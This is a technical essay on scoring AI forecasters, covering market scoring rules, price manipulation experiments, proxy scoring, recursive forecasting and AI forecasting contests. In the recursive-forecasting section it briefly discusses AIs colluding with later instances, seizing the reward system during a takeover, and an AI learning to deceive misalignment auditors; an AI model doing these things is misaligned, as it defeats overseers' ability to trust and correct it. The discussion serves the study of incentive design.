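Traders don't have to think about scores, because an automated market maker can sell them contracts at a price that rises as they buy. With b at $100, the trader in the example would spend $92 on about 139 contracts, which would pay out about $139 if the event happened. In a deeper market, where b is larger, she would have to spend more to move the price as far.

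The organiser subsidises the market, but only up to a limit. Each trader receives the score for their own forecast and pays the score for the previous one, so the organiser pays only the difference between the last score and the first. In a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, this is at most 0.69b. The subsidy is useful if an AI forecaster knows much more than anyone else, because a market scoring rule pays even a single trader to reveal what they know. In an unsubsidised market, rational traders would refuse a better-informed AI's offer, since the offer itself suggests that the trade is bad for them.

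### Misleading costs what others earn by correcting it

Now suppose the same trader first pushes the price down to 20% and later raises it to 80%, and nobody else trades in between.

| Trade | If Yes | If No | Expected by the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 20% | −0.92b | +0.47b | −0.64b |
| From 20% to 80% | +1.39b | −1.39b | +0.83b |
| **Total** | **+0.47b** | **−0.92b** | **+0.19b** |

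Her total is the same as if she had moved the price straight to 80%, whichever way the question resolves. The false price of 20% didn't lower her score, although for months it may have misled everyone who looked at the market. For a forecaster who trades alone, a market scoring rule has the same weakness as a final-report score.

If an informed rival moves the price from 20% to 80% before the misleading trader can correct it herself, the rival expects to make 0.83b and she expects to lose 0.64b. If the rival moves it only to 50%, she can still earn 0.19b by moving it to 80%, which reduces her expected loss to 0.45b. In both cases, misleading makes her worse off than honesty by exactly what the rival expects to earn. Misleading early therefore reduces a trader's expected profit only if better-informed traders act before she corrects the price.

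How long a false price stands does not directly affect the trader's loss. If a rival will correct the price anyway, the trader loses the same amount whether the correction comes after an hour or after 90 days. A time-averaged score would penalize the longer exaggeration far more.

However, a false price attracts competition. Someone who knows that the true chance is 80% expects to make more than four times as much when the price is 20% as when it is 50%. People may therefore research a question they would otherwise have ignored.

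The market also has to be deep enough for the loss to matter. The company in the second section will buy insurance for $40,000 if the forecast is 60% but not if it is 30%. The seller believes the chance is 30%, so it expects to make $10,000 by selling the policy. If others correct the price, the seller expects to lose 0.18b by pushing it from 30% to 60%, which is $18 when b is $100. To make one such push unprofitable, the organiser would have to set b at about $54,000, and could then lose up to $38,000 on a market that opened at 50%.

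### When a trader gains by waiting or bluffing

A trader with no outside motive may still do better by hiding what they know. The guarantee of honesty in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) covers only an expert's last prediction, which can't affect a price that the expert will later replace. The paper also explains why an expert might hide information before then. Suppose Ana trades, then Tom, then Ana again. If both eventually reveal what they know, their combined profit depends only on the opening and final prices, so Ana maximises her own profit by minimising Tom's.

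Whether honesty achieves this depends on how their information combines. In the first example, a factory's products are equally likely to be good or bad, and Ana and Tom have each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. In the second, Ana and Tom sit on a three-person committee that decides by majority. Each knows only their own vote, and all three votes are independent and equally likely to be Yes or No. Both markets open at 50%. The table shows Ana's expected profit if she reveals her information at her first turn and if she waits until Tom has traded.

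| Ana's private information | Reveals it first | Waits for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a product test | **0.193b** | 0.126b |
| Her committee vote | 0.131b | **0.216b** |

The two tests partly repeat each other, so whoever trades first gets the larger share of the profit. A vote, however, is more useful to someone who already knows the other vote. If Ana reveals a Yes, Tom can combine it with his own vote and move the price to either 50% or 100%. If she waits, she can make that more profitable trade herself.

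Chen and colleagues prove that both examples generalize. Honest trading is the only equilibrium under the logarithmic rule when signals are independent given the true answer, as with the tests, but it isn't an equilibrium when signals are independent of each other and jointly determine the answer, as with the votes. If trading has no fixed end, traders in the second case never reveal everything they know in a finite number of trades.

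Ana could also bluff by betting against her own information to deceive Tom. If she will vote Yes but moves the price to 25%, Tom will think she is voting No. If he is voting No too, he will move the price to 0%, although the true chance is 50%. Under the log score, there is no limit to what Ana can then earn by correcting the price. Real traders wouldn't be fooled like this for long. In an equilibrium with bluffing, traders have to vary their behaviour at random, since a predictable bluff would reveal their information.

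These results mean that the second section's account of Ban's work needs a correction. In his earlier paper, Ban concluded that an honest first report on a yes-or-no question is optimal only if one expert already knows everything the other knows. The product tests are a counterexample. Ban's calculation took the second expert's signal as given but didn't use it to update the chance of the event. His 2018 paper makes this update correctly, and its results agree with those of Chen and colleagues.

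The later paper also narrows his exception for signals that follow a joint normal distribution, such as analysts' estimates of a company's earnings. Ban finds that the log score makes prompt honesty optimal only if the errors in the two signals aren't too strongly correlated. If both signals are equally accurate and there is no informative initial public estimate, honesty is optimal for any correlation above −0.5. If Tom's errors have twice the standard deviation of Ana's, the correlation has to be between about −0.37 and 0.5. Under the quadratic score, honesty is never optimal with such signals, because a forecaster can gain from a large enough lie, though perhaps not from a small one.

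Ban gives an example in which an expert should withhold a signal at first. Suppose every signal about a company's earnings is either too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal probability. Anyone who sees one signal of each kind can average them to get the exact answer. An expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. If the expert reveals the first signal, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer on Monday, and the expert has only a 25% chance of being the one to announce it on Tuesday. If the expert keeps quiet on Sunday, the expert's chance rises to 75%.

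An AI would have to plan several trades ahead to exploit any of this. The AI traders in Galanis's experiment showed little sign of doing so, but an organiser shouldn't assume the same of more capable models.

### Paying more for early information

Ban considers three ways to remove the incentive to wait:

- **Give everyone the score of the final price.** Nobody gains by misleading the others, but nobody has a reason to hurry either, and people who know nothing get paid as much as experts.
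- **Pay each trader only their worst score.** A second trade can then only reduce a trader's profit, so everyone trades once and honestly. But they choose when to do so, and they keep any later news to themselves.
- **Discount later scores.** The market maker multiplies each score by a factor that falls over time, so information earns more when traders reveal it early.

Ban prefers discounting. In the committee example, scores from the first round would have to count at least 1.65 times as much as later ones for Ana to prefer honesty to waiting, since 1.65 × 0.131 is 0.216. He proves that if traders' signals are jointly normal and not perfectly correlated, a steep enough discount makes them report honestly and promptly again, under both the log and the quadratic score. He suggests reducing the weight on scores with each trade rather than each day, because traders trade most just after major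 news. This is also when they are most tempted to mislead, since they all have similar information that the price doesn't yet reflect.

To choose the discount, the organiser would need a rough idea of how traders' information is related. A very steep discount would be safe in theory, but traders would then earn almost nothing for late information.

Discounting alone doesn't solve the problem of the lone trader. If Ana pushes the price to 20% and nobody else trades, she receives the discounted score of 20% for that trade and gives back the same amount when she replaces it, so she still loses nothing by setting a false price.

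The organiser can fix this by re-entering the standing price every morning, as if a second trader had confirmed it. Ana then receives the score of a false price at Monday's factor but pays it back at Tuesday's lower one, so she keeps part of the penalty. If the factor falls from 1 to 0 in equal daily steps over 100 days, her total profit is b times her equal-weight average log score, minus a constant that she can't influence. An organiser who wants to use a market to penalise a forecaster without rivals for false prices therefore has to reproduce the time-averaged score.

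### Using the price as a yardstick

In the second use of a market, the AI doesn't trade but gets a proxy score, such as the penalty (q − m)² for a forecast q and a market price m. If the AI doesn't know m in advance, its expected penalty is

(q − average of m)² + variance of m.

The AI can't affect the variance, so it does best by reporting the average price it expects. This is why Witkowski and colleagues require the stand-in to equal the true probability on average. Individual prices can be wrong. If the true chance is 30% and the price is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, the best report is still 30%. The condition is different for other scores. The absolute error |q − m|, for instance, rewards honest reports if the median price equals the true probability.

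Scoring against an unbiased price would make an audit much faster. The variance of the price would replace the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), in the previous section's sample-size formula. If prices have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes about four questions instead of 336 to show that a forecaster who says 40% is worse than a correct reference forecast of 30%. But if prices on these questions are 10 points too high, the same audit will quickly favour the wrong forecaster with high statistical confidence.

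Witkowski and colleagues tested how well proxy scores identify the better of two forecasters. They took 210 pairs of volunteers from the Good Judgment Project who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they picked a winner on one set of questions, using either proxy scores or outcomes, and checked whether the same forecaster won on another 30 questions scored by outcomes. They estimate that, with 30 questions to judge from, scoring by outcomes identifies the better forecaster 82% of the time and proxy scoring 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, presumably because a few outcomes depend so much on luck.

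Their stand-in was the crowd's average forecast y rather than a market price. They extremized it, as the Good Judgment Project did, with the formula

y²/(y² + (1 − y)²),

which turns 70% into 84%. The adjustment makes sense because each person has only part of the evidence. In their illustration, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Two people each toss it once in private and see heads, so each forecasts a 68% chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%.

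An organiser could apply the same kind of correction to market prices. As reported earlier, a price of 70 cents on a political question a week before resolution corresponded to a chance of about 83%. A forecaster who correctly says 83% gets a penalty of 0.017 when scored against the raw price, while one who says 70% gets none. The correction has to be estimated from past questions of the same kind, because prices on sports matches showed different errors.

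### Copying the price, or moving it

An AI that can see the price gets a perfect proxy score by copying it. Suppose the price is 50% and the AI has good evidence that the probability is 70%. Reporting 70% gets a penalty of 0.04, while copying the price gets 0. Training on this score would teach a model to predict the market price, and would penalize it for departing from that price even when its own forecast is better. This is a risk for any contest that scores open questions against current prices, as the benchmark ForecastBench does.

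The organiser can reduce the problem by scoring against a later price that the AI hasn't seen. If the AI expects traders to discover half of what it knows within a month, it expects a price of 60% by then, so its best report is 60%. A longer gap gives traders more time to learn what the AI knows and brings the best report closer to the AI's own estimate of 70%, but it also delays the score. If traders never learn what the AI knows, a later price is no better than the current one.

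The problem is more serious if the AI's forecast affects the price, since many traders would look at the forecasts of an AI with a good record. Suppose the price starts at the AI's true belief and then moves halfway towards whatever the AI publishes. If the AI believes 30% and reports 60%, the price rises to 45%, and the proxy penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.0225. Because the penalty is a quarter of its normal size, the best exaggeration for a forecaster with an outside motive is four times as large. If the price moves all the way to the forecast, the penalty disappears and the AI can report anything.

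Witkowski and colleagues note a similar weakness when the stand-in comes from the forecasters' own reports. If the forecasters all agree to say 90%, the average is 90% and they all look accurate. Witkowski and colleagues were mainly interested in evaluating forecasters and left the question of how people respond to such incentives to later experiments. Several copies of one model are likely to share errors, so a stand-in built from their reports will probably have this problem even without any agreement. Leaving a forecaster's own report out of the average helps only if the others are independent.

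The safest arrangement is to keep the AI's forecast secret until the organiser has recorded the price, and to bar the AI and its owner from trading. This works for a test but not for a public forecasting service, whose purpose is to let people act on its forecasts.

### How good a yardstick prices are

The error in a market price depends on how far away the resolution is. Betfair prices move too much early in a match and too little later (see the section on revisions). Augenblick and colleagues measured this in more than 20,000 matches across five sports, dividing each match into 24 periods. All five sports showed the pattern, although hockey fitted it less well. In a typical sport, the excess movement in each early period was about as much as a price would add by rising three points and then falling back for no reason.

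A match lasts only a few hours, but the researchers found the same pattern over months in options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. These options are in effect bets on where the index will stand on a future date, when they expire. Across 955 expiry dates, the probabilities implied by their prices kept moving in the months before expiry, even though traders were hardly becoming more certain. In the last two weeks, the movement was no larger than the fall in uncertainty.

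For a question that stays open for months, the price on any one day probably overreacts to recent minor news, so a forecaster who sensibly ignores that news will look wrong by comparison. Comparing forecasts with the average price over a week or two should cancel some of this error. Averaging won't help near the close, when prices tend to react too little to important news.

Prices can also differ from probabilities because of traders' attitudes to risk. Augenblick and colleagues explain that people pay more for a contract that pays out in bad times, when they need the money more. If a crash and a boom are equally likely, the crash contract will cost more, and someone who reads prices as probabilities will overestimate the chance of a crash. The researchers tried many corrections for this, and none changed their main results. But this effect could bias a proxy score on questions about recessions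 or wars in favour of forecasters who overstate the danger.

Polls can produce better crowd forecasts than markets. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. They were randomly assigned to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the most accurate forecasts came from teams of up to 15 people whose answers were combined by a statistical algorithm. Atanasov and colleagues point out that this comparison used forecasters below the elite level, so it doesn't show how a market of top forecasters would do.

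A market price may also leave out some of what the market's own traders know. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked people trading on geopolitical events to state their beliefs as well. Combining these beliefs with the prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the researchers concluded that the beliefs contained information the prices didn't reflect.

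An organiser who can run a poll alongside the market should therefore consider scoring forecasts against a combination of the two. The combination would be closer to the true probability than the market price, and harder to distort by trading alone.

### How long a false price lasts

People have long tried to manipulate betting markets. Politicians, for example, have bet on themselves to look more likely to win. Many economists believed that such attempts would quickly fail because other traders would profit by undoing them. In a 1998 experiment, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

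Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, reached a different conclusion from a much larger experiment. They used Manifold, a platform where people trade in a virtual currency that they could exchange for donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to push the price up 5 points, push it down 5 points or do nothing. Each market had at least ten traders, and no push cost more than the equivalent of $2. The table shows the average gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down.

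| Time after the trade | Gap in prices | Share of the original gap that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved. Without them, the gap was still 5.9 points. Other traders corrected part of the error in the first week, but then mostly stopped. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that traders learn from prices. A trader who sees 55% instead of 50% may conclude that other people have good reasons for that price, and let it influence their own estimate.

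These numbers suggest that proxy scores are cheap to manipulate. Suppose an AI overstates a probability by 5 points, its owner pushes the market price up by 5 points, and the organiser compares the forecast with the price a week later. If the price has fallen back by a quarter of the increase, it is still 3.75 points too high, and the AI's quadratic penalty is only one-sixteenth of what it should be. The owner has spent $2 or less, and may get some of that back by selling the contracts while the price is still too high.

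Busier markets were harder to manipulate. The gap after a week was 4.9 points in markets where trading in the last 24 hours was above the median, and 8.1 points in the others. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the gap had disappeared within a week. An outside forecast also seemed to help. The gap was 5.3 points on questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 7.7 on the others, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). The researchers didn't assign any of these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain part of the results.

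Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, with pushes of 4 points that cost about $16 on average. The gap shrank faster than in the main experiment, but prices in the markets they had pushed up were still higher on all six days for which they had complete data. The sample was too small to show whether real money made the difference. Among markets with recent trading, the two experiments gave similar results.

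The experiment may understate what a determined manipulator could do, because the researchers traded only once in each market. Someone could push the price again each time it fell, or post misleading comments. On the other hand, other traders might correct a push of 30 points much faster than a push of 5 points, which leaves the price looking plausible. Most of the markets were also very small, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on markets where people trade millions of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi think a false price could last even longer there, because correcting it would take more money than most traders want to risk.

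Even unsuccessful manipulation can make a market less useful. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers could use market prices to choose between policies. Managers made too little use of the information in prices when the market had manipulators. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none.

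## Scoring a model against its own later forecasts

Many questions have no market, and a trader can easily move the price in a market with little trading. A developer who wants an early score can instead compare a model's forecast with one the same model makes later, when more information is available. Arun proposed a version of this, recursive forecasting, for models like the fictional Requiem, which optimize for accuracy only when it brings a reward soon. The model predicts its own next forecast at every step except the last, when it predicts the event.

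### From August to November

In Arun's example, a user asks on 7 August about a presidential election on 7 November. A reward in November would come too late to influence the model, so the developer splits the question into three links of about a month each.

| Date | What the model has to predict | Compared with | Reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September forecast of its October forecast | September's answer | 7 September |
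| 7 September | Its October forecast | October's answer | 7 October |
| 7 October | The winner | The election result | 7 November |

Suppose a model puts the probability that the challenger wins at 40% in August, 50% in September and 70% in October, and the challenger wins in November. Each forecast's penalty is its squared difference from the next forecast or, for the last one, from the outcome. The penalties are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and the first can be calculated in September. A direct Brier score would give the August forecast a penalty of 0.36, but it couldn't be calculated until November.

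An honest forecaster receives the same total penalty under both methods, on average. Recursive forecasting's three monthly penalties are the squared revisions, including the final one to the outcome. Augenblick and Rabin showed that these add up to p(1 − p) on average, where p is the first forecast. For the August forecast of 40%, that is 0.24, which is also that forecast's expected Brier score.

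### Why honesty is the best strategy

The argument works backwards from the election. The October forecast is scored against the election result, so under a proper score the model does best to report what it believes. The September forecast is scored against the October one, so the model does best to report the average October forecast it expects. If it expects to forecast honestly in October, that average equals its September belief, by the martingale property, so honest reporting is again best. The same reasoning then applies to August.

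Arun argues that if the model can foresee a mistake in its next forecast, its later self has a reason not to make that mistake, provided the later self is equally good at spotting it. The developer would explain this to the model, because the method depends on the model understanding how to earn its reward.

The method depends on the October link, which compares the last forecast with the result. Without it, a model that said 73% every month would get a penalty of zero on every remaining link, and so would one that always said 5%. An honest forecaster who moved from 40% to 50% to 70% would lose 0.05, so the scoring would discourage learning from the news. When the result counts, the October model scores better by abandoning a false 73%. The September model then scores better by predicting October's honest forecast, and so on back to August.

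A chain also handles early-resolving questions correctly if the developer treats an early outcome as the next forecast. In the two-period example from the section on early resolution, the next value is 100% in 20% of cases and 25% in the rest, so the average is 40%, the honest first forecast. A model that maximizes only this month's reward no longer gains by forecasting 100%, because it also gets a penalty when the event doesn't happen that month.

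The developer must reward each answer only for its own accuracy. The October answer affects two penalties, because it is both the target for the September forecast and a forecast of the election. Suppose the September forecast was 40% and the model's best estimate in October is 60%. The two penalties add up to an expected 0.28 if it reports 60%, but only 0.26 if it reports 50%. A model that minimized the sum would therefore adjust its forecasts too little in response to news. A short time horizon doesn't rule this out, since the September reward arrives on the day the model gives its October answer. Arun mentions that a model might collude with its later instances, but is unsure how serious the risk is.

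### Temporal difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal difference (TD) learning, a family of training methods whose basic idea *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015) describes as "learning a guess from a guess". The update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the situation on 7 August and s′ the situation on 7 September, and V(s) and V(s′) are the model's forecasts on those dates. The learning rate α determines how far the earlier forecast moves. If α is 0.1, a September forecast of 50% moves an August forecast of 40% to 41%. The term r is any part of the outcome that arrives between the two dates, so it is 0 before the election. On the last link, the result replaces V(s′).

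The discount factor γ has to be 1. If it were 0.9 a month, the rule would train the model to report a steady 40% chance as 36% in October, 32% in September and 29% in August.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the method's usual illustration, a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast rises from 50% on Monday to 75% on Tuesday, a TD method immediately raises forecasts for days like Monday. A conventional method changes them only after Saturday's weather is known, and the direction depends on whether it rained. Sutton argues that TD methods learn faster and predict better when evidence arrives gradually, as in elections, where each new poll changes the likely outcome.

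The error in Monday's forecast is the sum of all the later changes, through Saturday's. A version of Sutton's method called TD(1) passes each change back in full to every earlier forecast. Sutton proves that, for simple linear models, this makes the same total adjustments as training on the outcome. Recursive forecasting corresponds to TD(0), in which each change affects only the forecast just before it. Versions in between pass each change back to all earlier forecasts, with a smaller share going to older ones.

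TD learning adjusts a model to improve its forecasts, whereas Arun mainly wants to give a capable model a reason to report what it already knows. Recursive forecasting might therefore work before any training, if the model believes it will receive the promised rewards.

### How a shared bias builds up

Suppose the model has an incentive to exaggerate, such as a bias toward optimistic answers, and its forecasts account for the same incentive in later instances. As in the second section, let b be its gain per unit of reported probability, in units of score. Under the Brier score, the model's best answer at each link is the expected next answer plus b/2. If b is 0.04, the last forecast is 2 percentage points too high. The one before it predicts this inflated number and adds another 2 points. With five links, the first forecast is 10 points too high, while a direct forecast would be 2 points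 too high.

But this comparison assumes that the model gives a reward in five months the same weight as one next month. If it gives the distant reward a weight of w, the direct forecast is off by b/(2w), which is 40 points when w is 0.05. A chain of n links is less distorted than a direct forecast when w is below 1/n. The developer should also make each link as long as the model's time horizon allows, because each additional link can add bias.

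Arun notes that the bias grows linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. Under the log score, an answer q exceeds the expected next answer by bq(1 − q), so each link multiplies the odds by roughly 1 + b, and these increases compound. Exponential growth is worse than linear growth, but the actual errors are smaller under the log score. The table shows the first forecast in chains of different lengths under both scores when b is 0.04.

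| Links | True 30%, Brier | True 30%, log | True 1%, Brier | True 1%, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 30.9% | 3% | 1.04% |
| 5 | 40% | 34% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 70% | 49% | 41% | 2.2% |
| 60 | 100% | 82% | 100% | 10% |

The shift per link is at most b/4 under the log score and b/2 under Brier. The log score is therefore better for a model with a fixed outside gain, but a chain of 60 monthly links would make the forecast useless under either score.

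Some errors don't build up. If the model can't forecast elections well, the error in its October answer carries over to the earlier answers, but there is no reason to expect them to add to it. Arun expects the same of a model whose bias affects only the final forecast.

Training should reduce the bias that does build up, because each inflated forecast is higher on average than the next one. But the correction takes time to reach the first forecast. Suppose the five forecasts are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points too high, the model learns separately at each lead time, and each round of training closes half the gap between each forecast and the next. After five rounds, the last forecast is less than 0.1 points too high, but the first is still 5 points too high. Passing changes further back, as TD(1) does, would correct the first forecast sooner, but part of the reward for that forecast would then arrive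 too late to influence a myopic model.

The gap between one forecast and the next is also hard to detect. For events with a 30% chance and news spread evenly over five months, detecting an average fall of 2 points in the first month takes about 420 questions at a threshold of two standard errors. Detecting the full 10-point error from the outcomes takes only 84 questions, but the outcomes arrive four months later.

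### What has to be true for it to work

The developer must be able to trust both the outcome and the rewards. Arun worries about AIs that seize control of the reward system. If the question is whether AIs will take over by a certain date, and AIs that had taken over would record the answer as No, the best-scoring forecast would be 0%, however likely a takeover was. That forecast would then pass back through the chain to the first model. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that should resolve well before any takeover, or for early warning signs such as the failure of safety controls. Even those would have to come early enough that rewards set by AIs after a takeover couldn't influence the last model in the chain.

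A less dramatic problem is that the outcome may be measured poorly. The developer might ask which auditing technique will best detect misaligned AI, and judge this by tests on deliberately misaligned models. The forecaster should then name the technique that will do best on those tests, even though it may miss real misalignment.

The forecasts also mustn't substantially change the event. A chain makes self-fulfilling forecasts more of a concern if the model can act in the world between links. Arun suggests limiting the model to forecasting, though this would make it less useful. Earlier forecasts can also influence later ones. If the September model sees the August answer and moves halfway towards it, the penalty for exaggerating in August falls to a quarter of what it would have been. The same problem arose with the market price that followed an AI's forecast. The developer can prevent this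 in a chain by hiding earlier answers from later instances.

The developer also should not use the forecasts as a target for training another system. Arun gives the example of an AI trained to lower the forecast probability that it will appear misaligned in a future audit. The AI could succeed by learning to deceive the auditors, because the forecaster would then correctly predict that it will pass.

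The model also has to believe that the developer will follow through. If it thinks the exercise is only a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good immediately. Arun therefore recommends that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to AIs. Developers may not have to give the reward every time. A model with no outside gain still does best by being honest if it expects a reward half the time, as long as the chance doesn't depend on its answer. With an outside gain, halving the chance doubles the exaggeration on each link.

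Even if all these conditions hold, the method works only on models that want the reward. A model that wants to please its user would have no reason to change its answers. Success could also weaken a safety advantage that developers may value in a myopic model, which is that it doesn't plan far ahead, because a chain of such models can make long-range forecasts. Each instance would still be working for next month's reward, but the system would be more useful for long-term planning, including planning by people or AIs with bad intentions.

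### Has anyone tested it?

No published experiment appears to test recursive forecasting, and Arun reports none. A comment on *higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a similar scheme for human forecasters, with a chain of yearly forecasts that ends with the real outcome in 2050. A reply points out that ordinary markets should already work this way, because a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then.

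*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) proposes training a model's earlier forecasts on later market prices, or on its own later forecasts where no market exists. One example is a question asked in December about a SpaceX launch, with news of a test in February and the launch in March. Say the December probability is 50%, and the test will move it to 80% or 20%. The outcome then has a variance of 0.25 around the December probability, but the February probability has a variance of only 0.09, which makes it a less noisy training target. The paper's simulation suggests that a later price can be a better target than either the outcome or the original price, especially with a moderate number of similar events.

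The drawback is that later prices and forecasts can be wrong. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the choice between scoring against outcomes and scoring against prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Lee and colleagues suggest also using later forecasts to score questions that nobody can settle precisely, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. Those questions would have no final outcome, so the later forecasts would need some other check on their accuracy.

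In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Amit Levy trained small language models to predict the current prices of 512 busy Polymarket questions, rather than later prices. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that a model can learn to predict prices, but Levy didn't check the forecasts against the questions' outcomes.

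The thesis also illustrates why developers might want a less noisy target. When Levy trained models on real outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. But in a note added in October 2026, Levy says a flaw in the training method weakens these results. The method divided rewards by their standard deviation, which can distort the probabilities a model learns to report.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, left out that step and trained a larger model on outcomes. They replayed 1,028 resolved events, asked for forecasts at several dates before each resolution, and scored every forecast against the final result. On later events, the average Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one. Outcomes can therefore be a good enough training signal when a developer has plenty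 of resolved questions.

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence that a model's later forecasts are useful before resolution. Its system, Milkyway, forecasts the same open question repeatedly, compares its successive attempts and writes itself advice about what to check next time. On one set of 35 questions, Milkyway's score rose by 14.0 points between four days and one day before resolution, compared with 0.9 points for the same agent without the advice. On another set of 28, the gains were 16.9 and 7.8 points. Both samples are small and cover only a few days. Milkyway also doesn't train the model or reward it for predicting its next forecast, so these results can't show whether such a reward would produce honest answers.

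Outside language models, *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) reports success in training models on their own later predictions of when an event will happen. The targets came from a separate copy of the model that was updated more slowly. These targets consistently worked better than ones that changed at the same pace as the model, perhaps because moving targets are hard to learn from. The result supports the training method, but these models had no motives for a reward scheme to overcome.

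Developers can also avoid a long wait by training a model on another model's judgement of its research and reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes a model trained entirely this way, without any outcomes. Its Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions was 0.151, compared with 0.192 before this stage of training. Requiem's developers also relied on immediate grading. This result shows that such grading doesn't always favour polish over accuracy, but it doesn't cover the long-range questions on which Requiem failed, because every question had resolved by mid-September 2026, soon after the forecasts.

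The simplest alternative is to replay events that have already resolved, as Turtel and colleagues did. The model mustn't already know the outcomes, so the forecast horizon can't be longer than the time between the end of its training data and the present. Developers can test longer horizons by starting with an older model. A myopic model that can tell replays from live questions might also be accurate only on the replays.

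Replays would make recursive forecasting much easier to test. A developer could train a model to respond only to rewards that arrive within a month of simulated time, then ask it for three-month forecasts both directly and through a chain. Because the outcomes are already known, the developer could immediately check which forecasts were more accurate and whether a bias deliberately trained into the model grew with each link.

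## Which moments AI forecasting contests score

Replays are useful to developers, but most public claims about how well AI systems forecast come from contests on live questions. Each contest scores only some of a forecaster's reports.

| Contest | Which forecasts count | Time from forecast to outcome | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval bot tournament | The one standing when the question closes, 90 minutes after opening in spring 2026 | Up to about four months | Not required |
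| Metaculus Cup | Every standing forecast, in proportion to how long it stood | Up to about four months | Allowed and rewarded |
| ForecastBench | Forecasts for dates at various distances | A week to ten years | Not tested |
| Prophet Arena | Forecasts at scheduled times, except those too close to resolution | Several lead times for each event | Built into the schedule |

### FutureEval scores one early forecast

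FutureEval is Metaculus' programme for comparing AI forecasters with each other and with people. Its main tournament runs three times a year and is open to bots, which are programs that research a question and submit a forecast on their own. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a new question opened every two hours in spring 2026 and closed after 90 minutes. Each bot received a spot score for its forecast at the close. In 2024, Metaculus used the same kind of score with a 24-hour window.

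A 90-minute window leaves little time to mislead anyone before the scored moment. It also avoids the problem with questions that resolve early, because the one scored forecast has the same weight whenever the event happens. But the outcome often came weeks or months later, and nothing a bot forecast in between affected its score. A bot could give an honest forecast of 30% at the close, then show its users 60% until the question resolved, or ignore the question from then on. Metaculus tells bot makers that its normal FutureEval tournaments "do not require updating".

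The comparison with professional forecasters has the same limit. In spring, ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with each other, while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another, and gave the bot team a score of

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

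using the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. On yes-or-no questions, those scores correspond to giving the right answer about 18% and 1% less probability than the professionals did.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a further change to −0.26, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A tie doesn't prove the teams are equally good. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, which is compatible with a modest advantage for either side. Professionals also took the top four places in the summer ranking of individuals and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

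These results are good evidence that bots can research a new question quickly and give a sensible probability, but they provide no evidence about whether a bot would revise that probability when the news changed.

### The Metaculus Cup and frequent updating

The Metaculus Cup is a four-month tournament in which bots compete with human forecasters. Metaculus adds an average of four questions a week. Many close early, but some stay open for the whole tournament. The prizes depend on time-averaged scores, so a forecaster who misleads people in the first month of a question gets a lower score.

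AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, AFP reported the following month in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won before. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, shows a bot in first place and people in second and third on the 20 August leaderboard. At least one more bot must have overtaken both people in the final weeks. A question adds its score for the whole period only once it resolves, so the bot's rise doesn't show that it forecast especially well in those weeks.

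A bot might do well in the Cup because it judges questions well or because it never stops updating. We can use the identity in the section on revisions to estimate how much updating improves a score. If an honest forecast is several days old, its expected extra Brier penalty equals the fall in uncertainty over those days. Suppose a 100-day question starts at 50% and its uncertainty falls evenly from 0.25 to zero. The table compares forecasters who interpret the news equally well but update at different intervals.

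| Updates | Average age of forecast | Extra penalty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0 days | 0 | 0.126 |
| Every week | 3 days | 0.007 | 0.134 |
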